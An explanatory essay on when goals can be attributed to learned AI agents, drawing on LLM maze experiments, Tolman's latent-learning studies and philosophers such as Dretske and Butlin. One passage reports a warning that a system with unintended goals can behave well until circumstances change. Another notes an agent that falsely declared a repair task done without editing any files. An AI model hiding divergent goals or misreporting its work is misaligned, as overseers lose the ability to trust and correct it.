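# Attributing goals to learned AI agents from their behaviour across trials

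## Trials, learning and three senses of "goal"

Attributing a goal to a system means describing or explaining its behaviour by an outcome it pursues. People do this with each other, with animals, and now with learned agents, which are systems that act over several steps and whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Many learned agents succeed more often the more they attempt a task, and observers who see this readily say that the agent is trying to get something. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what such a statement means, and so about what would show it to be true.

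Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, set a language model to solve small mazes. The model sees only the four squares next to its position and has nine moves to get from the start to a target square. It gets three attempts at each maze, starting over each time with the same walls and target. The researchers trained one version of the model to make use of repeated attempts. Across 256 mazes, that version's success rate rose with each attempt, reaching 55% on the third. The same model without the extra training succeeded on 22% of its third attempts.

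Suppose an observer sums this up by saying that the model wants to reach the square. The record already contains every move and every success, so what the observer adds is a claim about cases outside it, for example that the model will find another route if someone blocks its usual corridor, or will go elsewhere if someone moves the target. The observer may also mean something about how the model came to behave this way, or about what happens inside it when it picks a move. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

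The wording of the task does not show what goal, if any, the model has. The prompt describes the assigned task when it states that the model's "goal is to navigate from the START position to the GOAL position". A model would have received the same sentence even if the prompt had no effect on its behaviour.

### Policy, reward and training

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the agent receives an observation (such as which neighbouring squares are open) and takes an action (one of four moves). Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. For a very simple agent the policy can be a table with one row per square. Today it is usually a neural network, whose output depends on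 a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A policy can also depend on the past. In the maze experiment it has the form π(a | h), where h is the history so far, consisting of every earlier attempt at this maze and the moves already made in the current one.

A reward is a number that scores what has just happened, such as 1 for arriving at the target and 0 for anything else. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward. A trial, also called an episode, is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting position to success, failure or the time limit. The environment then resets, so an observer can compare success from one trial to the next.

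Textbooks often define an agent's goal by its reward. In this sense, the goal describes the problem the designers have set. An untrained policy that moves at random has the same goal as a policy that never misses the target, so an observer can't use this definition to judge whether either of them is pursuing anything.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues trained their model on five games other than mazes, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack. The model had three attempts at each game, and the reward was the number of successful attempts. They ran the model four times on each game, then adjusted its weights so that actions from better-than-average runs became more likely and those from worse runs less likely. A run could still earn most of the reward after a failed first attempt if that attempt turned up information that made the next two succeed. The effect carried over to mazes, where the trained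 model entered an average of 4.69 new squares on its second attempt after failing the first, against 1.64 for the untrained model. A comparison model rewarded only for single attempts reached a 45% success rate on the third maze attempt, but this soon levelled off or fell from one attempt to the next.

### What changes between one trial and the next

A policy can do better on the next trial because its weights have changed, as they did over the 100 rounds of adjustment in the training just described. Strictly speaking, the agent that begins the next trial is then a slightly different policy from the one that finished the last.

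A model can also learn while its weights stay fixed, if the record of earlier attempts stays in its input. A language model's output depends on all the text in its input, so a line about a dead end can change the next move. Researchers call this in-context learning. It accounts for all of the improvement from the first maze attempt to the third, and if someone deleted the transcript, the model would start again as if the maze were new.

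A system may also write notes after one attempt and read them before the next. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a study of an agent that fixes faults in Python programs, compares such notes with full records. In one example, the first attempt declared the job done without changing any files. An agent retrying with the full record receives that one logged operation and the output of the failed tests, while an agent retrying with notes receives a list of suspected files and a remark that the earlier attempt modified none. The notes are shorter than the record but add a guess about which files are at fault. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes several systems that keep a larger store. One of them, Dynamic Cheatsheet, adds to an external memory as it works through a series of tasks, without changing the underlying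 language model.

These routes can produce similar rises in success but different behaviour. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares updating a model's weights with keeping past attempts in its input, using one model and 109 tasks in four environments. The tasks were related but not identical, and each was scored before the agent had adapted to it, so the scores measure what carried over from earlier tasks. Mean success was 28.8% with no adaptation, 37.0% with the better of two weight-update methods, 49.4% with the best way of retaining past attempts, and 51.6% with both. Agents with past attempts in their input looked up much less documentation, apparently because the input already contained the information they needed. On database tasks, they also began to submit answers without first running a query. The better weight-update method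 preserved more of this checking, while the other also reduced it.

Some apparent improvement has none of these causes. An agent that gets more tries will solve more tasks at least once, even if it learns nothing. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a memory system for agents, measures how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success when nothing updates the agent's memory. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve more than 99% of tasks at least once in eight tries, but its eighth try would be no better than its first. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, therefore compare agents that write notes with an agent that never updates its notes, and with the same agent after its notes are switched off. On simulated trading tasks, a method called SkillOpt beat the agent that never updates by 0.763 points on new episodes similar to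 those it had learned from. But over the held-out episodes it scored about the same with its written skills switched off, so the skills can explain little of the lead.

### Three senses of "goal"

In the predictive sense, a system has a goal if assuming that it has the goal predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats something close to this as the minimum for agency. On that account, a system has a goal when attributing the goal helps to predict, understand or control what the system does. A chess program qualifies, since assuming that it is trying to capture the queen can help an opponent guess its next move. A pocket calculator does not, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining.

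A toy cart can have a goal in the predictive sense without obviously having one in either of the other two. Its left light sensor is wired to its right wheel, and its right sensor to its left wheel. More light on one side makes the opposite wheel turn faster, so the cart turns towards any lamp. "It is heading for the lamp" predicts its path well, wherever the lamp is. But the cart has never learned anything, and no part of it represents arriving at the lamp.

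In the historical sense, a system has a goal if learning or selection produced its behaviour because of the outcome the behaviour brings about. Butlin (2022), in *Machine learning, functions and goals*, considers reinforcement learning relevant here because it is sensitive to an action's instrumental value, meaning how the action affects what the system will face later in the trial.

An example of this sense is an agent whose policy is a table with one move for each square of a particular maze. Training filled the table by keeping the moves that led to the target, and then stopped, so each move is there because of where it led. If someone then builds a wall across the path, the agent keeps walking into it until time runs out. We can predict this by assuming that the agent makes the move in the table, but not by assuming that it is trying to reach the target. The table also lists only moves,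 with no entry for the target as something to be reached.

In the outcome-representing sense, a system has a goal if it represents an outcome and chooses actions because it expects them to bring that outcome about. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a policy of this kind, which "consistently selects behaviors by predicting whether they will lead to" outcomes it favours. They add that a single neural network could do this without a separate planning component, if it had learned to represent outcomes and plans in its weights and activations. Dung reserves a higher grade of goal-directedness for such systems, and contrasts them with habits, where the system has learned which actions tend to be rewarded but does not represent what they lead to. A represented goal can also combine with new information to produce an action that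 did not have to be rewarded first. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a person who wants to avoid injury, learns that regular stretching matters for that, and adds stretching to a practice routine.

A newly written route-finding program has a goal in the outcome-representing sense and perhaps in no other. It has a map and a target square, and it picks each move because the map shows that the move leads to the target. It has no history of learning. If the map shows the wrong maze, the program will bump into walls, and an observer who knows the target but not the map will predict its moves badly.

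The model in the maze experiment is harder to classify than any of these. Supposing that it is heading for the target may well predict its third attempt better than rival descriptions do, though its 55% success rate does not rule those out. Its training rewarded finished games of Minesweeper and Wordle and never a step in a maze, so if learning gave it a goal, "complete the task in the prompt" is at least as good a candidate as "reach the square". As for representation, the model writes text before it moves, and in one run it wrote that it had earlier "failed to reach the goal. This time, I will explore right instead". That text mentions an outcome, but it does not show whether an expectation about that outcome determined the move.

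### Adaptive mechanisms

An adaptive mechanism is a process that raises success across trials without representing the outcome or choosing actions to bring it about. The process that filled the table can be an adaptive mechanism. After each successful trial, it adds a little to a number attached to each move on the path, and the agent favours moves with high numbers. The success rate rises, though nothing ever works out how to reach the target. Calling the process an adaptive mechanism rules out a goal only in the outcome-representing sense. An agent that learned this way has a goal in the historical sense, and it may also have one in the predictive sense as long as nobody alters the maze.

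On a purely predictive view, then, the difference between goal and mechanism is one of degree or usefulness, not kind. The cart's wiring diagram lets us predict everything that the description "it is heading for the lamp" does. The goal description is quicker to use and doesn't require opening the cart, but the diagram gives better predictions once a sensor breaks.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer can describe any system with outputs as if it pursued a goal. The observer could say that a broken thermostat has the goal of setting the room to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of rolling down the hill. Similarly, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits every possible behaviour, since no action scores better than another. To rule such cases out, an observer needs a further standard. A common one, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett,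 is how useful the goal description is. Abel and colleagues regard the choice of standard as arbitrary. Dung, who also builds on Dennett, holds that the patterns of behaviour that make a goal description useful are objective.

### Behaviour that nobody has observed yet

This matters in practice because people use goal attributions to predict what an agent will do in situations where nobody has observed it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that could see a whole grid and had to walk to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the square every time. Without the door, the key was useless. The model still reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves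 went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. An observer who had seen only the locked-door runs, and attributed only the goal of reaching the square, would have had no reason to expect a useless key to affect the model's route.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that the network pursued several goals depending on the maze's layout, and that a few features of a maze were enough to predict whether it would head for the wrong place. Predictions that assumed a single goal would have been good in some mazes and bad in others.

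Failure can also mislead an observer. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent that never reaches the square may lack the capability to do so, however directly someone asks, in which case its failures are not evidence that it lacks the goal. They also warn that a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended may behave well because good behaviour happens to serve its own goals. Its record would look the same as that of a system with the intended goals until the circumstances changed.

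## Improvement as the mark of purpose: Perry and Tolman

People inferred purpose from improvement long before there were learned machines. In the 1910s and 1920s, some American philosophers and psychologists wanted to define purposeful action in animals without appealing to what the animals feel. Two of them, Ralph Barton Perry and Edward Tolman, made docility, an old word for teachability, a large part of their definitions. An animal is docile in this sense if its behaviour changes over trials so that it reaches its goal more readily.

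### Perry on acting because of a result

In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Perry provisionally defines a purposive action as one that occurs because it agrees with the agent's expectation. For example, a person who opens a drawer because they expect to find a key in it is acting on purpose. Most of the paper then deals with processes that look purposive but do not meet this definition.

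A rolling ball slows and stops, and people say it tends towards rest. Perry answers that the moment of rest plays no special part in producing the motion. The ball slows in the same way whether or not someone picks it up just before it stops.

The thermostat is a harder case, because it counteracts whatever changes the room's temperature. Perry wrote the pattern as E + R = C, where E is what the environment does, R is the response and C is a constant result. If an open window lowers the temperature by three degrees, the furnace raises it by three. Perry found the same pattern in coughing, which clears a particle from the throat, and in birds that fly south before winter arrives.

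Perry thought it could make sense to call all of this purposive. But the furnace lights because the temperature has fallen, and it would light just the same if all its heat went up the chimney. Perry argued that a response occurs because of its result only if the result is the independent variable, meaning that the response occurs if it leads to that result and not otherwise. Natural selection does not meet this condition either. It may explain why animals have useful reflexes, but each animal still responds to the stimulus by a fixed rule. Perry therefore preferred to keep the language of purpose for "plastic or modifiable adjustment". His usage is stricter than the historical sense of "goal", which admits selection as well as learning.

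Learning seems to supply what the thermostat lacks. If a cat keeps the movement that opened a door and drops the ones that did not, its behaviour depends on what its movements achieve. Tolman reports in *Instinct and Purpose* (1920) that Perry, in his 1918 paper on docility, described the cat's behaviour in terms of an end mainly because the cat comes to select the successful act and reject the others.

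Perry's definition concerns a result that the agent expects, but learning can preserve a movement because of the results of earlier movements, even if the agent expects nothing. So although Perry defined purpose in something like the outcome-representing sense, docility is most directly evidence for a goal in the historical sense.

### Tolman adds persistence

Tolman thought that a cat could act on purpose without learning anything. His example was an experiment by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who shut a hungry kitten in a cage with food outside. The kitten squeezed, bit and clawed for eight or ten minutes until it happened to pull a wire loop or lift a latch. The door opened, and the kitten went out and ate.

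Tolman explained the struggle mechanically. Hunger puts the cat into an internal state, which he called a determining adjustment, that readies a class of movements. Each movement brings the cat up against another part of the cage, which sets off the next movement. The state lasts until some movement leads to food, and eating removes the hunger that caused it. In Tolman's terms, the state provides the purpose, the movements are the means, and the purpose is fulfilled when one of the movements ends the state. If the cat collapses from exhaustion or becomes too frightened to eat, the activity stops with the purpose unfulfilled. A cat that took just as long to get out on every trial would still have a purpose on this account, because it keeps going each time until it is out.

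None of this requires the cat to picture the food. Tolman contrasted the cat with a man trapped in a burning hotel who stops to think. The man imagines what lies behind a door, then at the end of the corridor, and moves when one imagined route reaches the open road. Tolman defined such thoughts as internal presentations of what the man would meet if he carried out some action. These thoughts are close to goals in the outcome-representing sense. Tolman held that the cat has few or none of them, but he credited both the cat and the man with a purpose.

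Many things count as purposeful if persistence is the only requirement. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps around at random when its battery runs low, and stops when it touches its charger, fits the 1920 account quite well, even if its hundredth search takes as long as its first. According to Irwin's review of Tolman's 1932 book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, Tolman now required both persistence and docility. To meet this requirement, the vacuum cleaner would have to get better at finding its charger.

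Lambert (1956), in *A Logical Analysis of Tolman's Theory of Learning*, noticed that Tolman used "docile" in two ways. Sometimes it means teachable, so that the animal is able to learn that one thing is a means to another. At other times it means taught, so that the animal has already learned this and chooses the most efficient route more often than the other routes. Learned agents can have either property without the other. For example, a policy with fixed weights and no record of earlier attempts in its input may be thoroughly taught but no longer teachable. Someone who observes it only after training will see a high success rate and no improvement.

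### The argument and its premises

Put in steps, the argument from docility runs as follows.

1. Over repeated trials, the animal's behaviour improves relative to some end.
2. The improvement depends on success at that end.
3. The best explanation of this is that the behaviour is for that end.

The conclusion is that the animal has that end as its purpose.

The first premise was never in much doubt as a report of what animals do in mazes. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a period in which psychologists of all schools agreed that rats made fewer errors and took less time with experience, but disagreed sharply about the cause. The problem is the phrase "some end", because the observer picks the end. Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, quotes the psychologist Weiss's comparison with raindrops. Nearly every raindrop eventually reaches the sea, so one could call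 the sea its purpose and each fall from leaf to leaf a means.

Raindrops reach the ground but do not get better at reaching it, so docility, or improvement across trials, seems a better mark of purpose than merely reaching an end. But improvement does not pick out a single end either. As the kitten gets out of the puzzle box faster, it also gets faster at reaching the food and at leaving a cramped space. Tolman described its state as food-getting, but Thorndike, who watched it, wrote that it paid little attention to the food and seemed simply to be struggling to escape.

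The second premise rules out improvements that do not depend on success. A river that deepens its bed may carry water to the sea faster every century, but the bed would deepen in the same way if the river ended in a lake. To show that an animal, unlike the river, meets Perry's condition, an experimenter has to change the result of its behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes.

Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, describes an experiment of this kind by Elliott. One group of rats ran a maze for bran mash, which they liked very much, and another ran it for sunflower seeds. The mash group ran faster until Elliott switched them to seeds on the tenth day. Once they discovered the change, they slowed down until they were slower than the rats that had always got seeds. So their speed depended on the food at the end of the maze. If rewards only strengthened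 running, it would be hard to explain why a history of better rewards left these rats slower than the others. But they had already found the seeds before they slowed down. Later experimenters used outcome devaluation to test animals without such feedback.

### The law of effect

Thorndike's own law of effect provides a rival explanation to the third premise. According to this law, when a reward follows a response, the connection between the situation and the response grows stronger, so the animal is more likely to respond that way the next time it is in that situation.

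Strengthening successful movements can greatly reduce the number of movements a cat needs to escape. Suppose a cat has ten movements available, only one of which opens the door, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their strengths. All the strengths start at 1, and each escape adds 1 to the strength of the movement that opened the door. At first, that movement has a one in ten chance of being chosen, so the cat needs ten movements on average to get out. After ten escapes, that movement has a strength of 11 out of a total of 20, so the cat needs fewer than two on average.

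This cat satisfies the first two premises. It improves, and it would not have improved if the door had stayed shut. Yet nothing in the cat represents being outside, and no expectation that the door will open causes its movements. The reward acts on the response that came before it. On Tolman's mature view, as Ormrod explains it, an expectation of the reward instead affects the response that follows the expectation.

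The law of effect describes an adaptive mechanism, so it defeats the third premise only if "for that end" has the outcome-representing sense. The law fits the historical sense well, and the philosopher Fred Dretske later based an account of goals on this kind of learning. A falling error curve cannot show whether the animal expects the outcome or the law of effect alone explains the improvement.

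Improvement may even remove some of the evidence for purpose, so that an animal that has improved as far as it can gives an observer less reason to credit it with a purpose than it gave on its first trial. Tolman supposed that one state lay behind the kitten's struggles because its movements varied while the struggle as a whole went on. In *Instinct and Purpose* he conceded that practice turns variable movements into fixed sequences. A baby's steps are irregular, but an adult's form almost a single act until a hole in the path breaks it up. He wrote that once the variability is gone, the underlying state may fade and perhaps disappear.

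### Does Paramecium have purposes?

Irwin's review mentions that experiments can show *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, to be both persistent and docile. Under Tolman's definition, a creature with no nervous system would then have purposes. A critic could reasonably conclude that the definition doesn't capture what people mean by "purpose". The table-filling agent described earlier also meets the definition, but only during training.

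Tolman could have replied that this was all he meant by purpose. He studied whole acts, such as running to a goal box, which he called molar behaviour. He held that these acts have properties, including purpose, that no one could discover from the underlying physiology alone. On this view, saying that *Paramecium* has a purpose means that it persists until it reaches some end and reaches it more readily with practice, which is true or false whatever happens inside the cell.

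Some historical work favours reading him this way. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the inner terms in Tolman's theories were tools for relating what experimenters set up to what animals then do. Tolman called them "merely an aid to thinking". Most psychologists and historians think he changed his mind in a 1948 article on "cognitive maps" and came to believe that rats really carry representations of their surroundings. Delmore disputes this, pointing out that Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again. Even if he did change his mind, he did so 16 years after the book in which he defined purpose by persistence and docility.

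The reply saves the definition but weakens the argument. If having a purpose just is being persistent and docile, then purpose cannot explain why the animal is persistent and docile, and the third premise adds nothing. According to Irwin, an inner process may still count as explanatory in Tolman's system once someone shows that a type of behaviour requires it. But the cat with ten movements shows that improvement under reward does not require an expectation. A defender of purpose in the stronger sense needs behaviour that the law of effect fails to predict.

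### Latent learning

Tolman believed he had found some. Ritchie (1964), one of Tolman's collaborators, writes in the memoir *Edward Chace Tolman* that one of Tolman's main contributions was to expose confusions in the belief that learning needs rewards. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Tolman and Honzik published in 1930, following earlier work by Blodgett.

Tolman and Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day and counted their wrong turns. All the rats were hungry, according to the group labels in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, so a difference in appetite does not explain the results. One group found food in the goal box every day, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onward.

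If learning requires reward, the rats that never got food should have kept making as many errors as at the start. The late-fed rats should have done the same up to day 11 and then improved gradually, as the always-fed rats did in their first week.

| Group | Expected if learning requires reward | Average errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fed every day | Steady fall | Steady fall |
| Never fed | No fall | Small fall over 17 days |
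| Fed from day 11 | No fall, then a gradual one | Small fall, then a sudden drop on day 12 |

Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure drawn from the data, shows the late-fed rats level with the always-fed rats on day 12. In Ormrod's account, the late-fed rats went on to do better. By day 12 they had found food in the maze once, and the always-fed rats had found it eleven times. A single meal at the end of a run with many wrong turns could hardly have strengthened all the right turns and none of the wrong ones. The natural conclusion is that the rats had been learning the maze for ten days, though their error counts had shown little of it. Tolman called this latent learning, and proposed that reward affects whether an animal uses what it has learned.

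This is strong evidence against the simple version of the law of effect, on which each rewarded run slightly strengthens the responses in it, but weaker evidence against all theories of that type. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and lists several persistent errors, including the claims that these experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary and that a cognitive map is the only possible explanation. The unfed rats did improve a little, and something other than food may have rewarded them, such as getting out of the maze. Tolman's own theory did not obviously predict the result either. Lambert notes that investigators doubted whether anyone could derive latent learning from it, and he had to build a formal version of the theory to derive some of the experiments.

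Another of Tolman's experiments seemed to show more directly that rats know where the food is. In 1946 he, Ritchie and Kalish blocked a path that rats had learned to take and offered them 18 others. The most common choice was a path that led roughly straight to where the food had been, and few rats chose the paths next to the blocked one. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) examined 12 studies containing 46 attempts to repeat the experiment, and only a few found the same effect. The review advises against inferring cognitive maps from this experiment, but it does not reject them in general, and there is other evidence for them.

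Artificial agents can reproduce latent learning, and researchers can inspect the mechanism behind it. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated agents in a 10×10 grid and in a maze modelled on Tolman's. Some agents had 50 trials with no reward, followed by 50 with a reward of 5 at the goal. Each unrewarded trial ended when the agent reached the future goal or ran out of time. Other agents had the reward from their first trial.

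The agents learn a quantity M(s, s′, a), an estimate of how often they will visit position s′ after taking action a in position s, with later visits counting for less. They can learn this by wandering about. They then value each action by multiplying those expected visits by the reward R at each position and adding up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) R(s′), summed over all positions s′.

With no reward anywhere, every action has a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another, however good its estimates of M are. Suppose M's entry for the goal at a junction is 0.8 if the agent turns left and 0.3 if it turns right. Once the agent learns that the goal is worth 5, left is worth 4 and right is worth 1.5, so its behaviour can change almost at once. In the simulations, the agents made no discernible progress during the unrewarded trials. When the reward appeared, their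 success rate rose faster than that of agents without the earlier exposure.

Such an agent stores information about where its actions lead, so it does more than strengthen rewarded responses. But its estimates are only averages over the paths it has taken, whereas the man in the hotel works through a route one step at a time. Latent learning is therefore compatible with a goal in the outcome-representing sense, but it does not require planning.

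More generally, a learning curve reflects both what an agent has learned and what it currently has reason to do. An agent may learn a good deal while its curve stays flat, and a sudden rise may come from a change in the reward. Early trials can even mislead an observer about which of two agents has learned more. Menezes and colleagues describe an experiment by Sutherland and Linggard in which rats had to find a hidden platform in a pool. Some rats had already practised in that pool with the platform in a different place, while others had only been in an unrelated pool in another room. At first the experienced rats took longer to find the platform, but they quickly overtook the newcomers once they had learned its new position. Someone who compared only the first few trials would have concluded that the experienced rats had learned less about the pool.

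## Learning history as the source of a goal

Perry and Tolman treated learning as a sign of purpose, but the philosopher Fred Dretske, writing mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, considered it part of what purposeful action is. In his view, an animal that behaves in exactly the right way without having learned to is not acting at all, much as a perfect counterfeit banknote is not money. To know whether a learned agent has a goal in this sense, an observer needs to know how its behaviour came about.

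### Dretske's three conditions

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain Dretske's starting point with a garage door that opens whenever the day gets warm. The warm air bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which switches on the motor. Someone who knows this may still ask why the owner connected a thermostat to the garage door. Perhaps the owner had found that opening the door cools the house. Dretske called the warm air a triggering cause of the door's opening, and the owner's discovery a structuring cause.

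In a trained animal, learning makes the connections. *Machine learning, functions and goals* sets out three conditions that Dretske placed on an action:

1. The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R state.
3. It learns this partly because R states correlate with that feature.

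Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one, finds it good to eat, and gradually learns to peck whenever it is in that state. If the state had not occurred with red pellets, pecking would not have brought the bird food, and it would not have learned to peck in response to the state. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state means. This makes the pecking an action, since a thought governs it.

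However, the thought is about the pellets, and the bird can meet all three conditions without representing the meal that follows. Meeting them therefore supports attributing a goal to the bird in the historical sense, but does not settle whether it has a goal in the sense that requires representing the outcome.

### Why learning and not evolution?

Engineers also connect internal states to outputs because of what those states indicate, and natural selection does something similar when it shapes instincts. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, objected that if learning can give a state its meaning during one animal's life, selection can do the same over the life of a species. A newly hatched cuckoo looks for other eggs in the nest and tries to roll them out. It has had no time to learn this, yet the obvious purpose is to remove rivals for its adoptive parents' attention.

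Dretske accepted this consequence in correspondence that Dennett quotes. He wrote that he did not think there could be innate beliefs, because beliefs and desires explain behaviour that an organism acquires during its life. A robot could have meanings of its own only after a period of learning.

Dennett also took up an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On Dretske's account, a state acquires its meaning during learning and can misrepresent things only after learning ends, but learning has no definite end. This objection is weaker against many machine-learning systems, because engineers stop adjusting the weights at a definite moment.

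Dennett's coin checker is a harder case for Dretske. It was built to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Dennett says that if the new owner chose it for that ability, accepting the local coin is now its function, though the device has learned nothing and has not changed internally.

Butlin's paper partly defends Dretske by arguing that, without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin admits that this reply is unsatisfying, and adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. That still doesn't explain why only the individual's own history, and not its ancestors', can give it a goal. In the historical sense, a goal can come from selection as well as learning, so the cuckoo chick has one,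 whatever it does or doesn't believe.

### A classifier that meets the conditions

Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives an image and assigns a probability to each category. An algorithm then compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the weights to make that label more probable next time. After training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training preserved the link between this pattern and the output because the pattern correlated with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three conditions. Yet it does not seem to pursue anything. Performing a function is not enough to make it an agent, since a heart also performs a function without being one.

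Butlin attributes the difference to the feedback. AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the right output for each input and no output affects which input comes next. A reinforcement learner gets a reward and a new situation that depends partly on what it just did, so it may have to pass up a reward now to reach a situation where it can get a larger one.

Butlin therefore amends Dretske's account to require that an agent's outputs come from a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about which inputs follow which outputs must influence the process, and that the process must promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

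Improving with reward is not enough to meet this standard. A program that learns which of ten slot machines pays best improves with practice, but its choices never change the situation it faces next, so Butlin does not count it as an agent. Much the same is true of the imaginary cat that learned by the law of effect which of ten movements opened the door. The amendment also excludes a program that plans with a map supplied by its programmer, because it has learned nothing.

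### How credit reaches an earlier action

Temporal-difference learning shows how a process can be sensitive to instrumental value without any planning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it calculates an error:

error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the agent has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent then adds a fraction of the error to its old estimate.

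Suppose each trial starts in a hallway. Turning left earns a reward of 1 and ends the trial. Turning right earns nothing and leads to a back room, where opening a box earns 10 and ends the trial. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update adds half the error. The agent happens to turn right and open the box on each of its first three trials.

On trial 1, turning right brings no reward and leads to a box with an estimate of 0, so the error is 0. Opening the box then produces an error of 10, which raises the box's estimate to 5. On trial 2, turning right again brings no reward, but the box's estimate is now 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the estimate for turning right to 2.25.

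| After trial | Estimate for opening the box | Estimate for turning right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 |

The estimate for turning left can never exceed 1, so from the end of trial 2 an agent that picks the action with the higher estimate will turn right, even though no reward has ever immediately followed a right turn. The right turn gained its value from where it led. This is what Butlin means by learning an output because it contributes to success over the episode.

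When the agent chooses, though, it only compares two numbers, and the number 4.5 contains no information about the box in the back room. Temporal-difference learning is therefore an adaptive mechanism, and the goal it gives the agent is historical rather than outcome-representing. Butlin accepts this limit and says the account is not meant to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals.

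### Minimal agency and action for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) draws a similar distinction among artificial agents, arguing that reinforcement learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward through a model of their environment can also act for reasons.

A model-based agent in the hallway would store the facts that turning right leads to the back room and that the box there gives a reward of 10. Before moving, it would calculate that 0.9 × 10 = 9 is more than 1. Its reason for turning right would be that the turn leads to the box. The R-Max algorithm works roughly this way. It learns one table of where actions lead and another of the reward in each situation, then calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. Such a system has a goal in both the outcome-representing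 sense and the historical one.

Dung objects that this amounts only to goal-directed control, meaning that the system chooses actions by calculating the value of their outcomes. Philosophers often require more than this for acting for reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine with different aims and revise in light of evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without these abilities. The two philosophers agree about what forward search does and disagree only about whether it counts as acting for reasons.

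*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent's essential property as its ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, and the definition does not mention history. The temporal-difference learner in the hallway has no such model and would not qualify, while a newly written route-finding program probably would. Under Butlin's conditions for minimal agency, the learner qualifies and the program does not.

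### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition depends on what the system would do if circumstances changed, rather than on how its behaviour arose. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

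The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right over ice, and ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of cheese, against 0.3 for choosing left. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten instead, a mouse whose goal is cheese should switch to choosing left after enough trials to learn of the change. It should also switch if the cheese is still on the right nine times out of ten but the ice carries the mouse the wrong way three times out of four.

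The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of cheese the same wherever it goes. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and aims under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy available. Real learners often don't, so a slow or clumsy mouse could fail the test while still pursuing the cheese. Passing the test also doesn't show that the mouse expects anything. The temporal-difference learner in the hallway would pass too if it kept learning and kept trying both directions, because its estimates would gradually adjust to the new rewards.

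Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat alone as an agent, because it would keep activating the heater in a cold room even if someone altered the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its creation process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

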